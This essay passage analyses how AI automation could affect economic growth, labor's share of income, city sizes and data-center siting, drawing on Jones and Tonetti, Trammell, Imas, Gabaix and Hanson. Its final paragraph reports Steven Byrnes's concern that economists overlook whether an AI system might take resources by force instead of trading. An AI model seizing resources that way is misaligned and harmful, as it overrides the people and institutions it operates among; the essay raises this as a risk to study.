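Imas cites a 2021 estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that income effects account for over 75 percent of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services. On that estimate, services grew mainly because people wanted more of them as they got richer, while the price changes Baumol described played a smaller part.

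### A tenfold improvement in half the economy

Suppose 50 workers make goods and 50 provide care, and each produces one unit. Goods workers then become ten times as productive, while care workers' productivity stays the same. Workers can switch sectors freely and earn the same in both, so care's share of jobs equals its share of spending.

| Elasticity of substitution between goods and care | Care's share of spending and jobs | Total output, compared with the start | Total output if goods productivity rises 100-fold instead |
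|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 91% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 | 76% | 2.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 9% | 5.5 times | 50.5 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, care ends up with three quarters of all spending, even though people now consume almost five times as many goods and only 50 percent more care. Growth also slows. If goods productivity rises by 10 percent a year, total output grows by 5 percent in the first year, when goods are half of spending, but by only 2.4 percent a year once goods productivity has risen tenfold and 0.9 percent once it has risen a hundredfold. Output approaches four times its starting level but never reaches it, however productive goods workers become.

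### Weak links

Care is the weak link in that economy, the slow task that is essential to output. Charles Jones thinks weak links have already limited the gains from computing. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes him pointing out that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

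Jones applied the argument to AI in a 2019 paper with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, which concluded that bottlenecks may hold growth down but that it could still explode if AI took over all production and all research. With Tonetti, he has now put numbers on it. They ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

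(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from infinitely good software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinitely good cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labor and on the falling share of income paid to computers. At that value, perfect automation of all cognitive work raises GDP by a little under a fifth.

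This calculation assumes that nothing else changed, which leaves the office workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, with the other assumptions unchanged, the gain would be nearly 50%. Retraining on that scale would take years, so the smaller figure suits the short run better.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, and machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, the country would have lost 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra capital and labor don't explain). They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge, year by year, which were automated. The results are sensitive to its answers. In the baseline, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at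 theirs. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, in a preliminary version from March 2026, depend on which part of the past they extend. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. If every machine improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. This faster version starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so its dates seem too early. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth in both versions eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slower version, growth would look the same with or without this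 limit for about 75 years, so a forecaster could not tell during that time whether the limit existed.

### When the last tasks are automated

A weak link stops limiting growth once machines can do that task. Jones and Tonetti's model has this property, and *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) says that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. The two sides mostly disagree about how soon that will happen. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) cites 13 percent growth by 2040 from the fastest scenario but predicts at least 30 percent, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links.

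Baumol's disease increases the incentive to automate the remaining tasks. In the example, the price of care relative to goods rises tenfold, so a care robot that was far too expensive at the start may later be a bargain. Trammell and Korinek make a similar argument about rising wages. A quartet still takes four people to play, but recording partly freed music from the disease by letting millions hear one performance.

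The formula also treats every task as essential to the economy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sports. The economy would carry on without professional football, but it would be in serious trouble if nobody could do its wiring. Trammell adds that a preference for human performers wouldn't slow the building of machines unless buyers also insisted on human labor deep in the supply chain.

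Weak links are a good reason to expect delayed growth as long as some essential tasks still need people, but not a permanent limit on growth, unless machines can never do some essential tasks at any price.

### Human work as a luxury

Even if machines can do everything, customers may want a person. Trammell calls such goods human-intrinsic, and a live concert is one if part of the point is that people are playing. He shows that even a mild taste for them could keep labor's share high. In his example, a person's satisfaction is

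u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods the person consumes and L the amount of human work. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only 1, so nobody needs human work to live well. But there is a limit to how much human work each person can supply, while machine goods can multiply. Suppose L stays at 1. If prices reflect how much people value one more unit, labor's share of spending is 9 percent when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. By then people have so many machine goods that another is worth almost nothing to them.

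Human work is also a luxury in this example. When K averages 5, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys none of it, while an extremely rich person spends about five sixths of their budget on it.

Actual households lean the same way, though much less strongly. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) traced the labor that went into what American households buy, including suppliers' labor. Richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services, but in an earlier version of the paper, labor's share of household spending stays between roughly 52 and 60 percent across the income range. Hubmer calculates that this tilt offset the replacement of workers by machines until the early 1980s. Equipment prices then fell faster, and labor's share of national income declined even though the country kept getting richer.

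*The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* estimates that richer households' demand for services explains 42 percent of the rise in high-skill workers' relative wages between 1980 and 2016.

### Trammell's case against his own example

Trammell expects labor's share to approach zero anyway, mainly because people keep inventing things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly everything on singers. A thousand years later, the share spent on song is still close to zero, because people now have new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, as other firms introduced new drinks.

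Struck and Velic (2019), in *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, attribute labor's lasting share of income to a steady shift in demand toward more sophisticated goods. This shift protects workers only if the newest goods need a lot of human work, as they generally have. Once machines can design and make new goods without human help, new goods would probably hurt workers.

People also have limited time, and an evening spent listening to a human musician can't be spent on something else. Trammell notes that many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber with a driver, and he doubts that rich passengers would take the Uber even if it were free. Other scarce things will also compete with human services for people's money. Mining alone makes up 1.2 percent of American GDP, slightly more than all of arts, entertainment and recreation. Countries at war and companies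 in court may spend whatever it takes to outdo each other, however cheap weapons and legal work become. People who want status can compete over who owns the most capital instead of who employs the most servants.

Imas thinks Trammell's examples are too narrow. He includes care, education, therapy and hospitality in what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing a service is part of its value. He claims that labor's share of income will remain substantial, but not that it will stay as high as it is now.

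### Care, sport, art and religion

Chess is the best test so far, because machines already play far better than humans. People still spend more in total watching humans play than machines. But millions can watch the same match, so spectator sports support only a few well-paid players. Trammell warns that labor's share could stay high because of a handful of stars while everyone else's pay shrinks relative to GDP.

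Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. The value of a human-made print rose 44 percent when it was the only copy instead of one of many, while the value of an AI-generated print rose 21 percent. Bidders seem to regard machine-made art as something anyone could reproduce. This supports the idea that people will pay a premium for human work, but the experiment didn't measure how much more of it they would buy if they were ten times as rich.

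Care could employ far more people, since a nurse can sit with only a few patients at a time. But patients want competent treatment as well as company, and as machines get better at treatment, patients who choose a person for it will give up more of their health. Families might keep paying for someone to sit with a dying parent and leave the medicine to a machine. Imas expects the human part of such jobs to become their main selling point, and mentions that Starbucks hired more baristas per store after deciding it had automated too much.

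Religion may be the sector safest from automation, because many rites require an ordained person. But economic growth is unlikely to make it a major employer, since Americans give only roughly half a percent of GDP to religious organizations and richer countries tend to be less religious.

### The income elasticity that would be needed

If machines do everything else, spending on human work has to rise much faster than income to keep labor's share where it is. When income grows by a factor of G,

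final share = starting share × G^(e − 1)

where e is the income elasticity of spending on human work, including any effect of its rising relative price. At an elasticity of one the share stays at its starting level, and below one it shrinks. The next table gives the elasticity needed for human work to reach 60 percent of income, about labor's share today. Arts, entertainment and recreation pay wages worth a little under 0.6 percent of American GDP. The figure of 15 percent for the broader group is a rough guess, based on Imas's count of nearly 50 million people in relational jobs and somewhat below-average pay.

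| Human work that survives | Starting share of income | Elasticity needed if income grows 10 times | Elasticity needed if income grows 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 0.6% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Care, education, hospitality and similar | 15% | 1.6 | 1.3 |

An elasticity of 3 is hard to believe. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, so they would have to spend about 80 times as much on the arts. Houthakker suggested an elasticity of 1.6 for everything other than food, housing and clothing, so the broader version is at least conceivable.

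Comparing rich and poor households at one date may still be misleading. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell points out that since the Dark Ages the rich have probably spent a larger share of their money on human performers than the poor have. Incomes have since risen hundreds of times over, but the share of spending that goes to performers is still about zero. If the income elasticity of spending on performers had been 1.5, a hundredfold rise in income would have multiplied that share by ten.

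Health care seems to point the other way. It grew from about 5 percent of American GDP in 1960 to about 18 percent now, while income per person rose about three and a half times, which implies an income elasticity of around 2. But for most of that time only people could give the treatment, so nobody knows how much of the spending was for having a person give it.

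## City sizes and the productivity of large cities

Much of the human work that might outlast automation, such as nursing and live music, has to happen near its customers, and most customers live in towns and cities. Forecasts of where people and machines will be located draw on two regularities that are easy to confuse. Under Zipf's law for cities, the number of cities larger than a given size is inversely proportional to that size. Under urban scaling, a city's total output, wages or infrastructure varies as a power of its population. Neither regularity implies the other. A country's cities could follow Zipf's law exactly even if wages were the same everywhere, and a country could have very productive large cities even if its city sizes followed no pattern.

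### Zipf's law

The formula is

number of cities larger than S = a / S^ζ, with ζ close to 1

where S is a population, a is a constant for the country, and ζ is the exponent. In an invented country whose largest city has 12 million people, the second has 6 million, the third 4 million, the fourth 3 million and the twelfth 1 million. Rank times population is always 12 million. The German physicist Felix Auerbach noticed this constant product in 1913, decades before the linguist George Zipf made it famous, as Cottineau-Mugadza (2025), in *City Size Distributions*, points out.

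In *Zipf's Law for Cities*, Gabaix ranked the 135 largest American metropolitan areas of 1991 and estimated an exponent of 1.005. The lower the exponent, the larger the biggest cities are relative to the rest. The next table assumes 100 cities follow the formula exactly.

| Exponent | Second city, compared with the largest | Largest city's share of all 100 cities' population |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | 54% | 15% |
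| 1 | 50% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 42% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 49% |

Real rankings are much less regular at the top. Gabaix and Ioannides (2003), in *The Evolution of City Size Distributions*, calculate that even if Zipf's law holds perfectly, the largest city will be between 1 and 20 times as big as the second, with 95 percent confidence. So one giant city doesn't contradict the law, but the law is little help in predicting its size.

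### Random growth

Gabaix showed that Zipf's law follows if cities grow at random rates that don't depend on their size. Under this condition, a town of 50,000 is as likely to grow by 10 percent in a decade as a city of 5 million.

In his simplest example, every city either doubles or halves in each period. Sizes are shares of the total urban population, so the average can't change. The probability of doubling must therefore be one third and that of halving two thirds, because 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. In each period, a third of the cities of size 1 grow to size 2, and two thirds of the cities of size 2 shrink to size 1. These flows cancel only if there are twice as many cities of size 1 as of size 2. The same holds at every step up, so each doubling of size halves the number of cities, as in Zipf's law.

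Something must also stop small towns from shrinking forever. Otherwise, city sizes keep spreading out into a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve.

The reasons for growth don't matter, so the same arithmetic could apply to firms or to AI agents competing for customers. Gabaix and Ioannides cite an exponent of 1.059 for the sizes of 5 million American firms in 1997.

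This process takes time, however. In Gabaix's simulations, cities come close to Zipf's law once the variance of their growth has added up to about 0.7. The estimates he lists put that variance at about 0.2 per decade for American cities in the 20th century, which implies 35 years, and at 0.05 for British cities in the early 19th century, which implies 140. For French and Japanese cities in the 20th century it was about 0.013, which implies more than 500 years, so if random growth explains their sizes, it must have been much more variable in the past.

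Lasting advantages break the result. If cities of every size have equally variable growth, Gabaix and Ioannides give the exponent over a range of sizes as

ζ = 1 − 2m / v

where m is how much faster than average cities of those sizes grow each year, and v is the variance of their yearly growth. With a variance of 0.01, an advantage of only 0.2 percentage points a year for large cities lowers the exponent from 1 to 0.6. Gabaix and Ioannides doubt that many advantages last long enough to matter. A city ranked fiftieth that grew 1 percent a year faster than the rest would need about 400 years to catch up with the largest, and by then other cities would probably have copied whatever made it attractive.

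### Exponents across countries and centuries

Kenneth Rosen and Mitchell Resnick estimated exponents for 44 countries in 1970. The exponents averaged 1.14 and ranged from 0.81 in Morocco to 1.96 in Australia. In a later study of 75 countries, Kwok Tong Soo found that over half had exponents significantly above one, so their cities were more equal in size than Zipf's law predicts.

Some of this spread is noise. When Gabaix and Ioannides drew artificial samples of 50 cities from a perfect Zipf distribution, the usual method gave exponents from 0.57 to 1.27, and its reported margin of error was about eight times too small. Cottineau-Mugadza pooled 1,962 estimates from 86 studies and attributed about 40 percent of the variation to researchers' technical choices, such as where to draw city limits and how small a town to include. Differences between countries and periods explained much less.

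Jeremiah Dittmar reported in 2011 that Zipf's law emerged in Western Europe only after 1500. He argued that medieval cities relied on nearby land, which limited the growth of the largest ones until trade and better farming eased the constraint.

González-Val (2017), in *Historical urban growth in Europe (1300–1800)*, used the same population data as Dittmar but replaced the fixed cutoff of 5,000 people with a statistical procedure that chose the smallest city to include in each century. With this change, a power law with any exponent, including Zipf's law, is rejected until 1600. A power law fits in 1700 and 1800, but a lognormal distribution fits about as well. The paper also found that small towns grew faster than large ones in every century, contrary to Gabaix's assumption. Growth looked independent of size only among cities of more than about 20,000 people.

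The two studies disagree by about a century on when the law appeared, but both find that the fit improved over time. González-Val attributes the poorer early fit to Europe's cities not yet forming a single system. He cites another estimate that Europe's largest cities were still too small for a power law in 2006, possibly because people still seldom move between countries. Zipf's law therefore seems to hold only where people can move freely among the cities in question. Such a requirement is called a scope condition.

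### Why larger cities might produce more per person

The formula for urban scaling is

Y = c × P^b

where Y is a city's total output, P is its population, and c is a constant that all cities share at a given date. If b is one, output per person is the same everywhere. If b is above one, it rises with city size, somewhat like increasing returns in a factory, except that the gain is spread over a whole city. *Urban Scaling and Effects of Municipal Boundaries* (2022) puts b at about 1.15 in the Netherlands, so a city with twice the population produces about 2.22 times as much.

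The physicist Luís Bettencourt proposed a reason for expecting a value near 7/6, or 1.17. Ortman, Cabaniss and colleagues (2015), in *Settlement scaling and increasing returns in an ancient society*, set out a simple version. People gain from meeting each other, but they have to cross the settlement to do it. The cost of crossing rises with the settlement's width, which is proportional to √A, where A is its area. The number of meetings rises with density, P/A. If settlements spread until the cost equals the benefit, then √A is proportional to P/A, so

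A ∝ P^(2/3)

As a town fills in, people move along streets instead of across open ground. The theory assumes that each resident adds a length of street proportional to the average distance between neighbors, √(A/P). The total area of streets is then proportional to P × √(A/P), which works out as P^(5/6). Finally, each person's meetings depend on how many people share the streets, and output depends on the total number of meetings:

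Y ∝ P × P / P^(5/6) = P^(7/6)

A city with 64 times a town's population would cover 16 times the area, have 32 times the street space and produce 128 times as much, or twice as much per person. The derivation requires no assumptions about markets or machinery, so it should hold for ancient settlements too.

### Pre-Hispanic Mexico and Tudor England

Ortman and colleagues tested it on the Basin of Mexico, where archaeologists had mapped about 4,000 sites before modern Mexico City covered many of them. The sites span more than two thousand years before the Spanish conquest and developed independently of Old World cities. Across 48 political units, the volume of public monuments built per year rose with population to the power 1.177. Across 80 settlements, the combined size of houses rose with population to the power 1.190.

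Both estimates are very close to 7/6, but they are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for monuments runs from 1.03 to 1.33. At the bottom of that range, a polity with ten times the population built 7 percent more per person, and at the top it built more than twice as much per person. The measures are also indirect. Rulers of large states may have been better at forcing people to build pyramids, and for most sites the surveyors estimated population from the area and density of broken pottery.

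England's tax rolls of 1524 and 1525 are unusual in recording both the number of taxpayers and the amount they paid. Cesaretti, Lobo and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing returns to scale in the towns of early Tudor England*, found an exponent of 1.27 for 93 towns. The rolls leave out the poorest people, so if large towns had more of them, this figure is too high. Under deliberately extreme assumptions about the missing poor, the exponent fell to between 1.06 and 1.17, still above one. Tax receipts aren't output, though, and a few very rich merchants could make a town look more productive than it was.

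Together the two studies are decent evidence that larger settlements had higher output per person long before industrialization, but weaker evidence for the value of 7/6.

### Redrawing the boundaries of English cities

Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, asked how much the exponent depends on the definition of a city. They drew more than 20,000 maps of the cities of England and Wales, varying how dense a neighborhood had to be to count as urban and how many of its workers had to commute to a city for the neighborhood to count as part of that city.

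The exponent for patents varied a good deal from map to map and with the minimum population a town needed to be included. With a minimum of 10,000 people, larger cities produced more patents per person, but with a minimum of 50,000 the effect was no longer statistically clear. Some places with more than 100,000 people had no patents in ten years, while Cambridge had a great many. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024), a review, adds that changing the boundaries can sometimes move an exponent from below one to above one, and that the choice of statistical method also matters.

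The result for income is more damaging to the theory. Total income rose roughly in proportion to population on all the maps, so larger cities had no clear advantage per person. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) also could not reject a proportional relationship. Arcaute and colleagues suggest that London may be so closely tied to the rest of the country that treating other cities as separate makes little sense. But if the tax rolls are a fair guide, England had increasing returns in the 1520s and not in 2001, which is hard to reconcile with a law that follows from geometry.

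### Comparing cities is not the same as watching one grow

Even where the exponent is clearly above one, it may not describe how a city changes as it grows. Nearly all the estimates are cross-sectional, meaning they compare many cities at one date. A forecaster usually needs a longitudinal estimate, which follows one city through time.

*Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) compares how total wages scale with population across cities and within individual cities over time, using data on 363 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. The cross-sectional exponent was 1.13 in 2006 and barely changed over the period. The exponent for individual cities, measured over windows of about five years, averaged around 4 to 5 and varied widely between cities.

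Suppose Riverton has 1 million people who earn $50,000 each, and Portsburg has 8 million who earn $65,000 each. The cross-sectional exponent relating total wages to population is then 1.13. If Portsburg is richer because of its harbor, and total wages in each city rise in proportion to its population, Riverton's people will still earn $50,000 each when there are 8 million of them, not the $65,000 that extrapolating from the exponent would give.

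Marquis and Barthelemy split the cross-sectional exponent into three parts:

b = average(bᵢ) + Cov(x, a) / Var(x) + Cov(x, (bᵢ − average(bᵢ)) × x) / Var(x)

Here x is the logarithm of a city's population, bᵢ is the exponent along that city's own path, and a is the height of the path, or how much the city earns for reasons other than its size. The second term is positive if larger cities tend to have higher paths, as Portsburg does, and the third is positive if they respond more strongly to growth. In the example, the three terms are 1, 0.13 and 0. For American wages, the last two together subtract more than 3 from the average, and their fluctuations largely cancel, which is why 1.13 looks so steady.

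The figure of 4 to 5 doesn't measure the benefit of size either. Suppose pay rises by 4 percent a year in every city, and one city's population grows by 1 percent a year. Its total wages then grow by about 5 percent a year, which gives an apparent exponent of 5 even if size has no effect on pay. If a city hardly grows, its apparent exponent can be enormous. Marquis and Barthelemy discuss this problem in their supplement and describe a study of Brazilian cities that removed the national trend. Some of the individual exponents for GDP then moved close to the cross-sectional one, but those for water pipes did not.

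Their evidence on land is cleaner. In 19 cities, the built-up area grew roughly in proportion to population as each city expanded, though density sometimes changed once along the way. But when the same cities are compared at one date, area scales with population to the power of 0.5 to 0.7, which would suggest that cities get denser as they grow. The derivation of 7/6 starts from an area exponent of 2/3, so its first step may describe how cities differ from each other but not how any of them grew.

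So the American exponent of 1.13 looks like another confluent relation in Haavelmo's sense. It has persisted for decades, but it depends on the mix of cities in the United States, and a forecaster has no reason to expect a new kind of city to fit the same curve.

### Hanson's giant cities

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulated minds (ems) to live in a few enormous, dense cities. Traffic limits the size of human cities because people have to travel to meet. Ems can meet in virtual reality without moving their hardware, so their cities could grow much larger.

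Hanson also extrapolates from the size of human communities. Foragers lived in bands of about 30 people, farmers in villages of about 1,000, and industrial workers in cities of about a million. Each number is roughly the square of the one before, so the next would be a trillion.

This extrapolation is very fragile. Repeated squaring magnifies any error in the starting point. If forager bands had 20 members, the same rule gives a next city of 26 billion people, and if they had 50, it gives 39 trillion. The result also depends on which communities we compare. Cottineau-Mugadza puts ancient Rome at between half a million and a million people and today's largest cities at 30 to 40 million. If we compare the largest cities, the move from farming to industry multiplied community size by between 30 and 80, far less than squaring would. And as with Hanson's growth eras, there are only two transitions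 to learn from.

We can't use urban scaling to predict how productive such a city would be, because the result depends too much on the exponent. Compared with a city of 10 million, a city of a trillion would produce 6.8 times as much per worker with an exponent of 7/6, 4.5 times as much with 1.13, and the same amount with an exponent of 1, which fits English incomes.

### Does congestion limit cities?

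The argument about giant cities can rest on congestion alone, without the squaring rule. Marquis and Barthelemy report that total traffic delay in 101 American cities rises with population to a power of 1.31 to 1.39. That implies about 27 percent more delay per person in a city twice as large, compared with only 9 percent higher wages per person. If the drawbacks of growth keep rising faster than the benefits, further growth eventually stops being worthwhile.

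The stopping point is extremely sensitive to the cost of congestion. If benefits per person rise as P^0.13 and costs as P^0.35, the best size for a city is proportional to

(benefits / costs)^(1 / 0.22)

where both are measured in a city of some standard size. Halving the cost of congestion then makes the best size 23 times larger. These are cross-sectional exponents, so the figure of 23 deserves no weight as a forecast. But it does make Hanson's prediction easier to understand. When costs outrun benefits only slowly, removing a large part of the costs can change the best size of a city by orders of magnitude.

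### Does closeness matter to software?

The weak point in Hanson's argument is that distance both limits cities and makes them worthwhile. In the scaling theory, people crowd together because crossing a city is hard, and crowding makes them productive. If meeting someone is equally easy at any distance, people have no reason to crowd, and the exponent falls to one. Ortman, Cabaniss and colleagues (2014) note in *The Pre-History of Urban Scaling* that the benefit of size also disappears if people visit only a small part of their city. Virtual meetings would remove the traffic, but they might also remove the reason to crowd together.

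Hanson needs some other reason for distance to matter, and the speed at which ems think could be one. He expects a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so an em that fast would notice delays that people never do.

| Distance | Time for a message and a reply | How long it feels at 1,000 times human speed |
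|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 100 km | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| 1,000 km | 10 milliseconds | 10 seconds |
| 10,000 km | 100 milliseconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |

At that speed, conversation would be easy across a city, awkward across a region and hopeless across an ocean, so minds that talk constantly would have a good reason to live close together.

It is much less clear that other AI systems would. An AI bookkeeper that exchanges written messages can work on something else while it waits for a reply. Copies that share their skills also don't need to learn from neighbors, and such learning is one of the usual explanations for why cities are productive.

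Training a model requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, which favors putting them in one building, but engineers have been making this less necessary. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a training method called DiLoCo that, in tests on small models, needed 500 times less communication between groups of chips.

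### Remote work and AI in human cities

The pandemic was a large but messy test of whether closeness still matters to people. Surveys by José María Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis suggest that Americans worked from home on about 7 percent of paid workdays in 2019, around 60 percent in the spring of 2020, and a little over a quarter in 2023. Arjun Ramani and Bloom found that many people and businesses left the centers of the largest American cities, but mostly for those cities' suburbs. That is what we would expect from people who still go to the office two or three days a week.

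Workers seem to gain something from going to the office. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large company and found that those who sat near their teammates received about a fifth more comments on their code. Most of that advantage disappeared when the offices closed. If an AI system can give the same comments, sitting near colleagues will be worth less, though people may want company for other reasons.

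AI could also reduce big-city pay directly, because city centers specialize in the kind of office work that AI does best. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 to map where employers were hiring for tasks that AI could do. Those jobs clustered in Beijing's technology, finance and business districts. After the release of ChatGPT, neighborhoods that had been one standard deviation more exposed to AI in 2018 had wages about 13 percent lower than they would otherwise have had, but they kept attracting highly educated workers.

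The timing raises doubts about the cause. Wages in the most exposed neighborhoods peaked in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared and while the Chinese government was tightening its rules for technology companies. He and colleagues control for this, the pandemic and the property slump, and their estimate holds up. But the effect for 2024 alone is smaller and no longer statistically significant, and the data cover only advertised pay in one city. The study is therefore stronger evidence of which neighborhoods could lose the most than of how far wages have already fallen.

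If machines eventually do most of the work, people will have less need to live near a job. They might then choose a city for its weather, family or nightlife. The human populations of cities could still follow Zipf's law, since Gabaix's argument doesn't depend on why people move, but wages would no longer keep people in the largest cities.

### Electricity and the siting of data centers

Hanson's few giant cities also require power to be available wherever the machines gather. The history of data centers offers some support for clustering. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of them, partly because internet companies began exchanging traffic there in the 1990s and others wanted to be nearby.

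But electricity has become a serious constraint on such clusters. Data centers used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023, and large new ones there may wait years for a connection. In Ireland they used about a fifth of the country's metered electricity that year, and the grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. Some of the largest AI sites begun since then are far from any big city. OpenAI and its partners chose Abilene, Texas, a city of about 130,000 people. Meta chose a rural parish in Louisiana, where the local utility planned new gas-fired power plants to supply the site.

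Data is much easier to move than electricity. A single modern optical fiber could carry everything a billion machine workers wrote at 100 words a second, while a new high-voltage line can take a decade to plan and build. For machines that don't need constant conversation, it makes sense to put the chips near the power supply and send the work to the customers.

If each machine worker in a city of a trillion used 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, the city would need 20 terawatts, roughly what all of humanity uses today. Solar panels supplying that much power would cover an area about the size of Spain. If the machines filled a square 100 kilometers on each side, they would give off about ten times as much heat as the ground receives from the sun. Hanson considered cooling in detail and thought its cost would rise only slowly with a city's size. More efficient hardware would also help.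 Still, the city would have to bring in most of its energy from far away, an expense that spreading the machines among many power sources would avoid.

Gabaix and Ioannides' formula can show which force is stronger. If fast communication gives the largest computing sites a lasting growth advantage of 0.2 percentage points a year, the exponent for sites falls to 0.6, as it did for cities, and a few sites dominate. If power shortages slow the largest sites' growth by the same amount, the exponent rises to 1.4 and site sizes become more equal. Computing capacity has recently grown much faster than cities do, so both the advantages and the variance could be far larger than in this example. The pattern might then become visible within years instead of generations.

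## Whether AI agents behave as theories of people assume

Gabaix's explanation of city sizes requires little more than random growth. Most other regularities depend on people who respond to prices, know what they want and can keep what they earn. In an economy of machine labor, many of the buyers, sellers and managers could be AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one). A forecaster who applies economic theory to these agents assumes they resemble people in the ways the theory requires.

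### The argument from scarcity and competition

Hanson's *The Age of Em* relies on a general argument for extrapolation. Economic theory starts from competition for scarce resources, and it has worked reasonably well in societies with very different laws, religions and technologies. Ems would also compete for scarce computing, energy and space. So a forecaster should start from standard theory and depart from it only for a specific reason.

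Some of the best evidence for this comes from prison camps and experiments on rats. R. A. Radford, an economist held in German prison camps during the Second World War, described how prisoners used cigarettes as money. Prices rose when new cigarettes arrived and fell as the prisoners smoked them. In the 1970s John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and colleagues gave rats a daily budget of lever presses to use on root beer and Collins mix. When one drink required more presses for the same amount, the rats drank less of it.

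Gary Becker showed in 1962 that demand can fall when price rises even if buyers don't think at all. Suppose shoppers have $100 each and divide it at random between bread and cloth. On average they spend $50 on bread, which buys 50 loaves at $1 each but only 25 at $2. This drop comes from the budget limit. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the human traders in a laboratory market with programs that bid at random, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss. The programs captured almost all the possible gains from trade.

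But a forecaster can't predict much from scarcity alone, because results like Engel's law and Baumol's disease also depend on what particular buyers want. If the random shoppers' budgets double, they buy twice as much bread, so they don't follow Engel's law. They also spend half their money on bread at any price, so they buy half as much when its price doubles, whereas Baumol's disease requires buyers who don't cut back much when something becomes more expensive.

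### Which people would be copied

Hanson fills in many details by assuming that ems, which are copies of people, will probably behave as people usually do in the same situation. In the Econlib review of Hanson's book, Caplan objects that employers would pick only a tiny group of the most "robot-like" people to copy. These humble workaholics with little personal life may not behave like the average person.

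Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that workers have already varied widely. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Workers in rich countries today also accept more ranking and open dominance than most foragers or farmers would have. We still understand those earlier people by analogy with ourselves, and Hanson thinks ems would be similar enough for the same method to work.

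Caplan also expects ems to be slaves, because most people wouldn't see them as human and they wouldn't be human under the law. *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, another of Hanson's posts, quotes Caplan's estimate that at least 90 percent of the book's details would then be wrong. Hanson doubts that slavery would be profitable. Threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and he thinks ems are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive today, who aren't motivated by torture.

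In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says he read up on the economics of slavery and found no reason to think that all ems would be slaves, let alone docile ones. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objects that some statements in Hanson's summary of that literature are wrong, but takes no position on ems.

Much of the disagreement is about sympathy. In a later Econlib post (2016), Caplan confirms that he sees sympathy, even between strangers, as a huge influence on social outcomes, including which side courts favor. If people feel no sympathy for ems, any pattern that depends on sympathy could fail.

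Caplan's objection is strong against Hanson's social details but does little to weaken the copying argument, which works the same way whether the copies are docile or proud. The objection is stronger for AI systems that aren't copies of anyone, because their developers can shape them much more freely than Hanson's employers could by choosing among human volunteers.

### Neither labor nor capital

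Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks economists' basic categories are misleading. Labor is something people do, and its supply grows slowly. Capital is something people own and can build more of, but it takes no initiative. An AI system that could found a company, learn a new trade and operate any robot would have properties of both. Byrnes argues that economists tend to classify such a system as capital and reason about it as if it were an injection-molding machine, so they never ask what it is trying to do or whether it might take things by force instead of trading for them.

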